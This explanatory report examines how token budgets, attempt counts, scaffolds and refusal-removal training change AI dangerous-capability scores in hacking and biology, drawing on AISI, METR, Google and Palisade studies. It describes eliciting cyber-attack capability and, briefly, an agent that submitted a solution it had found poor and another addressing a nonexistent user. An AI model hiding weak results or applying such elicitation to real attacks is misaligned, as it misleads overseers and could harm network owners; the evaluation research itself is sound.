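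The cyber results hardly changed. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. Even with the extra training, the model solved nothing in larger simulated networks without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in this kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on hacking added little.

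The biology tests began with obvious obstacles that the team could remove, while the cyber tests began with a model that already cooperated and had already received a great deal of relevant training. Because of this starting-point effect, the results don't show that biology responds to effort and hacking does not. The study also used fairly little data for the extra training and simple software around the model, so it may have missed further gains in either domain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either domain, but that conclusion applies to one model from 2025.

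The study also provides a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performed about equally well on general tests but whose data was not cut in the same way. After training to remove refusals, the two models also did about equally well in biology. Halving the data had no substantial effect here, but this is weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether.

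### Does coding skill carry over to hacking?

Commercial investment arguably distorts the comparison with cyber much less than one would expect from the spending figures. Attacking software requires reading code, writing code, running commands and recovering from errors, all of which a coding assistant practises constantly. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes Claude's earlier skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as a by-product of developing generally useful assistants. Better general training might also have corrected many of the failures in OpenAI's study. To this extent, money spent on coding also raises the cyber score, so cyber has received some training effort even though nobody trained the model to attack.

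Developers have also begun to train for cybersecurity on purpose. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, a small research team there worked on improving the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, repair them and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as writing malware. But attackers also need to find vulnerabilities, so some of what the model learned for defence could help them.

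On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% within ten attempts, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also solved more in one attempt than Opus 4.1, Anthropic's leading model two months earlier, solved in ten. Anthropic attributes the results to its focused work, but Sonnet 4.5 also differs from the earlier models in its general training, and the post reports no result for a version of Sonnet 4.5 without the cyber emphasis. The figures therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the small team's work.

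Developers have a strong incentive to keep investing in cyber skills, because defenders are paying customers. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* advertises Claude Security to security teams. If measured cyber ability has grown faster than software ability since 2025, part of the reason may be that developers have started to train directly for a skill that had previously improved as a side effect of other training. The growth would be real, but it might not continue at the same rate once the easy improvements are gone. It also would not measure how much cyber skill comes automatically with a given improvement in coding.

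Biology is different because nobody can openly sell help with biological weapons, so no product brings in users and revenue and exposes failures the way a coding assistant does. But there is a market for help with ordinary laboratory work, and Barber and Denain mention a partnership between Anthropic and Benchling, a biology software company. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous skills can be a by-product of training in general science, as well as in cybersecurity.

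Gains from training probably carry over more slowly in biology, because a program can check a software repair in seconds, while the only sure way to check many laboratory procedures is to carry them out. Written questions are easier to grade, so a model may improve quickly at answering questions about an experiment without becoming equally good at helping someone perform it.

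## Token budgets and number of attempts

Testers decide how many tokens a trained model may use on each task and how many tries it gets. These choices are easier to study than training because a tester can vary them on a single model and see how the score changes. McFadyen and colleagues did this on seven benchmarks in their June 2026 AISI study.

### How the AISI study worked

The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted 86 command-line tasks from TerminalBench, 100 software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 FrontierMath problems, 100 medical conversations from the hard part of HealthBench, and 100 expert-level academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues left out that exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with many attempts could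 guess the answer.

All six models used the same simple scaffold, in which the model reasons, takes an action, receives the result and repeats. They could run shell commands and Python on the software and mathematics tasks, but had no tools for the medical and exam questions. Runs could use millions of tokens, more than a model can take in at once, so whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction.

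A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. To save money, a second model ended the run when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. In one version of the experiment, the model received the same acknowledgement after every answer, right or wrong. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five runs per task in each version.

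The cyber results come from data that AISI had collected separately. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Five models attempted The Last Ones, the long simulated attack. The procedure was similar to the main experiment's, but the models always learned whether they had succeeded. Only four of the ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag challenges were also in the main experiment. The cyber and software results may therefore differ for more reasons than, say, the software and mathematics results do.

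### Drawing the effort curve

McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best score, so one long run also shows what the model would have scored with any smaller budget. The effort curve is the average over all runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s(i) × [1 if κ(i) ≤ t, otherwise 0]

N is the number of runs and t is the token budget. On most benchmarks, s(i) is 1 if run i ever produced a correct answer and 0 otherwise. κ(i) is the number of tokens the model had used in run i when it first produced a correct answer. Suppose a model makes four runs, solves the task after 2 million tokens in one and after 8 million in another, and fails in the other two. Its score is 25% for budgets from 2 million up to 8 million tokens, and 50% from 8 million onwards. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit.

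The curve can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring is generous, since a user who cannot check the answers might take the wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

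To judge whether a curve had flattened by the end, they calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at cap = [score at cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 70% with 5 million tokens and 71% with 10 million, the slope is about 3.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (1 / log₁₀(2)). The researchers call remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

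### What larger budgets added

The table below compares the usual budgets in published evaluations with the larger budgets in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
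| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. (AISI does not specify whether this means 25 percentage points or a quarter of the earlier score.) The table might suggest that larger budgets would not improve scores on software benchmarks, but the two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. One million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range, and most of the improvement comes between there and the top.

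Many published scores probably come from low token budgets. The TerminalBench leaderboard limits time rather than tokens, with limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task and a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by checking how many their own models had used within that time. The longest limit corresponds to 7.3 million tokens, so a task with the median limit presumably gets much closer to 1 million.

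Readers often cannot find out which budget was used to produce a score. The researchers checked 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks and found that 69% did not state a token limit. More than half did not give the number of independent runs per task, and 46% did not say how many answers the model could submit.

Even a token budget at the top of the usual range is not always enough. According to the slope test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

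Performance on SWE-Bench Pro looks flatter, with only some of the models still improving at the cap. However, only 0.3% of runs with feedback and 7.9% of runs without it used the full 30 million tokens. Most of the others ended because feedback confirmed the answer was correct or because the model kept giving the same answer. The gain is therefore small more because models stopped producing new answers than because they used the extra tokens without success. A different scaffold or stopping rule might have improved their results.

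### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens and more

The evidence for large budgets is stronger for cyber tasks. In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private hacking tests on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

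The success rates AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so a similar gain would take 5 million extra tokens at a budget of 5 million and 25 million extra at a budget of 25 million. Even so, the average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 challenges in the June study would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on easier challenges and almost $100 on a few of the hardest.

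Irregular suggests choosing budgets by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs at $2 each produce one success, the cost per success is $20. If ten runs at $10 each produce eight, it is $12.50. As the budget grows, the cost per success usually falls at first and then rises, because more of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. This measure helps estimate what an attack would cost, but the budget that minimizes it can be well below the one at which the success rate plateaus. An attacker determined to get into a particular system may keep paying after the cost per success has started to rise.

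AISI and Irregular made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and they could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. They tested only cyber tasks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest performance on some software tasks may not keep improving at large token budgets. On cyber tasks, the June study supports the March result, because all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens.

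The longest tests use even larger budgets. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve with a larger budget.

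AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower. In the June study, which used the newer version, its average result on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, high but short of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, also levelled off, but probably because it could not get any further. The other three were still improving at the 100-million-token cap, so their results are only lower bounds on what they can do.

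### An elasticity for cyber

AISI's July results make it possible to estimate the effort elasticity, b, for hacking. For the most capable current models, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grows by a factor of 7 while the budget grows by a factor of 20, so:

b = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65

At this elasticity, doubling the tokens lengthens the horizon by about 57%, and using ten times as many makes it about 4.5 times as long. AISI also reports that one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range of budgets, which gives an elasticity of log 6 / log 20, or about 0.60.

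These are rough estimates. AISI rounds the horizons, which alone could put the first figure anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.7. The figure is also an average over the range of budgets, so it may not hold within a narrow part of that range and could be much too high beyond 50 million tokens. It describes narrow hacking challenges, not whole attacks on defended networks, and it measures the effect of more tokens, not of better tools or further training. The elasticity can also change between models, and AISI finds the trend in horizons over the past year about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

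AISI's results do not provide a matching number for software, because McFadyen and colleagues measured the percentage of tasks solved rather than a time horizon. The software elasticity is probably well above zero between 1 million and 10 million tokens, given the 25% improvement, and perhaps close to zero between 16 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. So neither domain has a single elasticity that applies at every budget. The cyber estimate still implies that a hacking test with only 2.5 million tokens would understate the horizon at 50 million by a factor of 7, which is more than enough to reverse a comparison with software.

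### Why longer tasks need more tokens

A likely reason for this sensitivity is that longer tasks require more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking challenges, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled human would need. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

Here c is a constant, and AISI estimates α at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if α is 0.7, and twice as many if α is 1. AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens to try to measure the work the task requires, rather than tokens the model wasted.

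A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose that α is 1, so that the tokens needed grow in proportion to task length, and that an hour-long task needs at least 1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then rules out every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable the model is, while a half-hour task still gets five times its minimum.

The power law also allows a rough check on the elasticity. If tokens were the only obstacle, the length of the longest task a model could complete would be proportional to the budget raised to the power 1/α. The elasticity would then be between 1 and about 1.4, and the 20-fold increase in AISI's budget would have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, but it lengthened only 7-fold. Much of what stops models on long tasks is therefore probably something other than the cap, such as a wrong approach that more tokens do not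 correct.

AISI has not yet published the full analysis behind the power law, and its round numbers do not quite fit the formula. It says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, but with α at 1 or below, a 60-fold increase in human time should increase tokens at most 60-fold. The fit also leaves out tasks that no model solved. Some of those may have needed more tokens than the cap allowed, and leaving them out would tend to underestimate α.

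Even so, if software and hacking tasks both need more tokens as they get longer, an equal token budget is tighter for whichever benchmark has the longer tasks. Ten million tokens may be ample for repairing a bug but far too few for a long attack such as The Last Ones.

### Attempts as part of the budget

A tester can also spend effort on more attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

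1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 3% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once 26% of the time with 10 attempts, 60% with 30 and 78% with 50. If a table counts a task as solved after one success, the same model's results will vary widely with the number of attempts.

Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench depended on how attempts were counted. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems that take a human several hours, scored so that a poor starting solution gets 0 and a good solution by a human expert gets 1. Google first reported an average of about 0.15, counting single attempts. It then recalculated the result for the same model by METR's method, which gives credit for the best of several attempts, and got 0.73. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes the updated figure, but its text still says that the model achieves roughly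 10–30% of human expert performance on average.

The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains that this method gives the model 32 hours per problem, which it can use for 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google made more runs than this budget allows, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 or 16, and took the best score in each sample. The best runs reached between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. Google still concluded that the model was below its warning level for automated AI research, because Google had set that level above human performance on these relatively short, self-contained problems.

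Both 0.15 and 0.73 are valid scores. The first is closer to what a user gets from asking once, and the second is closer to what a research team gets if it can run many attempts and measure which is best. On one of the problems, the model had no access to its score and could not choose the best run, so Google used the average. Outside the test, too, a person benefits from 43 attempts only if they can recognise the good one.

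In its hacking evaluations, Google made 5 to 50 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a benchmark of key hacking skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts per challenge, while earlier models had 10 to 30. Google reports a significant increase in capability on this benchmark. It may well be right, but some of the increase could come from the extra attempts, as in the second invented case above.

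Google's coding scores mostly count a single attempt. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, on which the model made several attempts and then chose the one it judged best. This rule is still stricter than the one for hacking challenges, because the model can choose wrongly, whereas a hacking challenge counts as solved if any of 50 attempts works. Google's coding and hacking percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

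The AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues uses a stricter rule. To exclude lucky successes, it counts a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 64% of the time, but at least twice in five attempts less than 1% of the time.

Letting a model submit several answers within one run can matter as much as running it several times. Resubmission raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro by 14.4 points, while nearly doubling the tokens raised it by only 0.3. The gains from resubmission on the other benchmarks ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made less difference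 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. The researchers did not measure these effects on the cyber tasks, because AISI had collected those data only with feedback.

They also compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the full budget, the ten short runs did better on average on every benchmark:

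| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Scores can plateau within one long attempt and still improve a lot with fresh starts. On HealthBench, the effort curve for a single run is almost flat after 16,000 tokens, but splitting the budget between ten runs adds 28 points. (For this comparison, the researchers converted HealthBench points into a pass or a fail.) The software tasks need more tokens before splitting helps. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs overtook one only at a total of about 23 million to 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did slightly worse with it.

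The number of attempts a danger evaluation should count depends on the attack. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it failed, so counting the best of many attempts is reasonable when nobody is watching. In a defended network, failed attempts may alert the defenders. AISI's simulated attacks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so their results at large budgets may overstate how well a model would do against a defended network. In biology, a person may be unable to tell which of 50 plans is correct without doing the laboratory work.

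### When the danger test gets the larger budget

AISI's harder cyber tests allow many more tokens than published software evaluations usually do. By a rough estimate from the cyber elasticity, the 14-hour hacking horizon would fall to about 4 hours with 7.3 million tokens, the most that TerminalBench usually allows, and to just under 7 hours with 16 million, the top of the range for SWE-Bench Pro. Comparing the 14-hour figure with a software result from a much smaller budget can therefore make danger look too high relative to usefulness, the opposite of the usual worry about danger evaluations.

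How far a score understates a model's ability depends on how close performance is to its plateau at the token budget used. If software performance levels off by 16 million tokens and hacking performance is still rising at 50 million, a software score measured at 16 million is near its maximum, while a hacking score measured at 50 million is still too low. But a software score from a run with 1 million tokens may be much further below its maximum than the hacking score is.

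Sometimes the capability benchmark gets the larger budget. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens, ten times the limit on The Last Ones, on MirrorCode work that would take a human engineer weeks. MirrorCode is a test from Epoch AI in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. Many of AISI's hacking results also come from runs with only 2.5 million tokens, less than the upper end of the usual range for either software benchmark.

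## Scaffolds, tools and access restrictions

A large token budget helps only if the software around the model, called the scaffold, uses it well. A language model produces text, so it cannot open a file or attack a server by itself. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold finds the command in the model's text, runs it on an isolated computer, adds the output to a record of the work so far, and calls the model again with the longer record. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

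A fault at any of these steps can look like a lack of ability. The scaffold may fail to recognise a command because the model formatted it in an unexpected way, or it may cut off output that the model needed. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes several such limits in the software supplied with InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level. The model saw only its last five actions and at most 500 characters of each output. It had only ten actions per challenge, and it often found the hidden text but ran out of actions before submitting it.

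### Better tools for hacking tests in 2024

Two projects from 2024 greatly raised hacking scores without training a new model. The first came from Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. Meta had concluded from its CybersecEval2 tests that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought Meta's method made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a program's source code and required it to reply with an input that would break the program, without first writing out any reasoning.

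Glazunov and Brand instead used Naptime, a scaffold that lets a model browse the code, run Python, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its answer works. Each attempt could have up to 16 steps. The table below gives their results for buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than the section can hold. A score of 1 means the model solved every challenge.

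| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Project Zero's headline result was an increase in score from 0.05, reported in Meta's paper, to 1.00. Project Zero used both better tools and more attempts, but the tools clearly mattered more. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt with Naptime, and only 0.20 in 20 attempts without it.

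The scaffold also changed how much progress the test could detect. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.01, so the two models looked equally incapable. With Naptime, they scored 0.71 and 0.04. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model can use such a scaffold only if it is capable enough to chain several tool calls together correctly. An evaluator who used Meta's method for both models would have missed most of the improvement. Switching to Naptime for only the newer model would have led the evaluator to attribute some of the scaffold's effect to that model.

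The instructions also affected scores. Neither prompt stated that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program's use of memory. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The scaffold accounts for less of their second headline result, an increase from 0.24 to 0.76 on harder memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 presumably belongs to a different model. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that makes memory errors easier to detect, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for one attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. The Naptime scaffold then raised it only to 0.36. The scaffold helped more over 20 attempts, raising the score from 0.42 to 0.76. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the challenges, those scores fell to 0.32 and 0.55.

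In the second project, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 95% of the InterCode-CTF challenges they attempted. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29%, and another team 72%. The Palisade team used common tools and prompts and did not need the interactive hacking tools that the 72% team had built.

The increase from 29% to 95% reflects a change of model as well as scaffold, because Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0 and Palisade used newer OpenAI models. Palisade's results for GPT-4o give a better estimate of the scaffold's effect. With the original software, GPT-4o solved 30% of the challenges in one attempt and 50% within ten. With ReAct, a scaffold in which the model writes down a thought before each action, it solved 83%. Reaching 95% also required 30 actions per challenge, up to five attempts, and plans written by OpenAI's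 o1-preview.

Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of the final system at a time. The success rate fell to 91% without the extra software packages, 90% with ten actions instead of 30, and 85% with the original method of reading the model's commands. No single change undid most of the gain, which suggests a tester has to get many small things right.

Some of the success may come from memory. The model occasionally submitted the answer to a different challenge, and it gave nine correct answers when asked to answer without solving the challenges. Turtayev and colleagues could not determine how much of the benchmark was in the training data, but they still believe the improvement is genuine. Memory is unlikely to explain all of it, since GPT-4o had the same training when it scored 30%.

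Both projects used easy or artificial challenges. Glazunov and Brand stressed that a security researcher spends much of their time finding the right place to look in a large system, whereas each of these tests supplied a small program with a known flaw. The results show that the earlier tests understated what the models could do on those challenges, but are weaker evidence about attacks on real systems.

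### Scaffold effects in newer models

Developers have since trained their models extensively to work in steps and use tools, so the scaffold might now matter less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions at two difficulty levels, three times each, with three scaffolds.

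The plain scaffold was ReAct. In the second scaffold, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that carried out the steps and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a technical fault on Anthropic's side.

| Model | Level 1 (points) | Level 2 (points) |
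|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before the study, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 went from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with all three scaffolds. Someone who compared Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 using only ReAct would therefore underestimate Opus much more than GPT-5.5.

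The 28 points are probably an upper estimate of what the scaffold contributed. When Starace counted the attempts affected by the fault as failures, the gap was 14 points. Excluding those attempts corrects for the fault, but it can inflate the gap if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools: ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Those two organise the work differently, but in Starace's statistical model they improved Opus's odds of success over ReAct by similar amounts, about 3.3-fold and 3.6-fold. Much of Opus's gain may therefore come from the tools rather than from planning or review. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before it acts.

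The right scaffold depends on the question the tester wants to answer. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard scaffold and 90% with one its developer designed for it. Both scores describe the same model, so the 30-point difference comes from the scaffold, not from progress over time. The lower score allows a comparison under equal conditions with other models run in the standard scaffold. The higher score is a better estimate of what the model can do with software that suits it.

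### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

The results above raise the possibility that evaluators need the developers' own products to draw out a model's full ability. In February 2026, METR published a test of whether two such products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, lengthen a model's time horizon compared with METR's own, simpler scaffolds. Both products contain scaffolds for software engineering, and their developers have put a great deal of work into them.

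METR usually uses ReAct or Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan the next steps. Both products also give the model much longer instructions, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

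METR measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To estimate the uncertainty, it used a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

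Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. METR was concerned that the products might need more tokens, because the effort curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened. It repeated the Claude Code measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Records of individual runs suggest why the products did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to make further changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On another task, the model could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, it used up most of the queries in a script that did not print the results.

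METR lists several weaknesses in the test. Its adaptations of the two products were still rough, and some requests to the models timed out. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work better in Codex, although METR doubts that using it would more than double the horizon. The comparison may also have put the products at a slight disadvantage, because METR compared each one with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. Preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

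In late 2025, METR ran an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for Codex. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and less than an hour with Codex. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two measurements used different sets of tasks and the 95% confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. With intervals this wide, METR's tests can rule out a very large advantage for the products more easily than a moderate one.

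### When product work carries over

METR's findings are compatible with the large effects on GAIA and in the 2024 hacking tests. All of METR's runs used a capable scaffold with a large budget, and switching between such scaffolds changed little. The large gains in 2024 came when testers added something the model had lacked, such as a debugger, and much of Opus 4.7's gain on GAIA may have come from different web tools. Whether a scaffold supplies what the task requires therefore matters more than whether it is a commercial product.

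Some kinds of product investment help more in evaluations than others. Training changes the model, so its benefits carry over to any scaffold, including an evaluator's. A good file editor helps on tasks that involve editing files. But METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking on the work as it goes. Features that help a model report to a person are of little use in an evaluation where nobody is there to answer.

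A developer's coding score from its own product and an outsider's hacking score from a plain scaffold may therefore be more comparable than they look, if the outsider's scaffold is competent and has the right tools. METR's evidence for this comes mainly from software tasks, though its task suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. Hacking may require specialised tools that a scaffold built for software lacks.

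Products matter more directly when the danger is that AI will help a person with little skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people attempted hacking challenges with chatbots that used the leading models of August 2025. Even with eight hours, both novices and technically skilled participants found the challenges very difficult. RAND now believes that anyone who can install Claude Code can solve the same challenges.

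The models have also improved since the study, so RAND's comparison does not isolate the effect of the product. But the product removes much of the work a novice would otherwise do, such as copying commands from a chatbot and interpreting the errors. An evaluation of what novices can do should therefore include the products they can buy, even if those products add nothing to the model's score when it works alone.

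### The charge that developers under-elicit danger tests

Two organisations can get very different results for the same model. RE-Bench is the set of machine-learning research problems on which Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended heavily on the number of attempts. On a subset of these problems, METR scored 0.51 with the model often called Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic later reported 0.21 for that model and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The difference between the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

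Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Anthropic counted a single attempt at each problem, while METR's usual method counts the best of several, so the scaffold may explain only part of the gap. Anyone comparing METR's 0.51 for the older model with Anthropic's 0.24 for the newer one would conclude that the ability had halved, but Anthropic's own figures show a slight increase.

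In 2025 critics used this discrepancy to argue that AI companies under-elicit their models in danger evaluations and so underestimate the risk. They also objected that companies sometimes left out important tools, or recorded a failure when a model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. A real user could fix these problems. The critics acknowledged that they chose their examples selectively because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples are good evidence that under-elicitation happened in particular tests, but they do not show how common it was or how much it usually lowered scores.

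One reply to the critics is that benchmarks exaggerate practical ability. The tasks are short and self-contained, while real work requires a model to keep track of much more information. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes a similar argument. Earlier models could solve many coding tasks that were an hour long yet made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, so METR treats its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on practical ability.

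That argument is reasonable for the absolute level of risk, but it does not make the comparison with usefulness fairer. METR's examples concern software benchmarks, so the discount applies to usefulness too. If testers under-elicit only the dangerous tasks, the danger score is still too low relative to the coding score.

Developers can answer part of the criticism by telling outside evaluators which elicitation methods they know. For the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model. METR did not independently verify these assurances, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Readers of the report can still see what METR assumed about elicitation, which they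 could not learn from a score alone.

### Which version of the model was tested

Many models refuse dangerous requests, and developers often add safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. Refusals and classifiers can both lower a danger score without changing what the model can do. They affect ordinary work much less. In Starace's study, content filters interfered in only 28 cases across 6,255 planned runs on general-assistant tasks.

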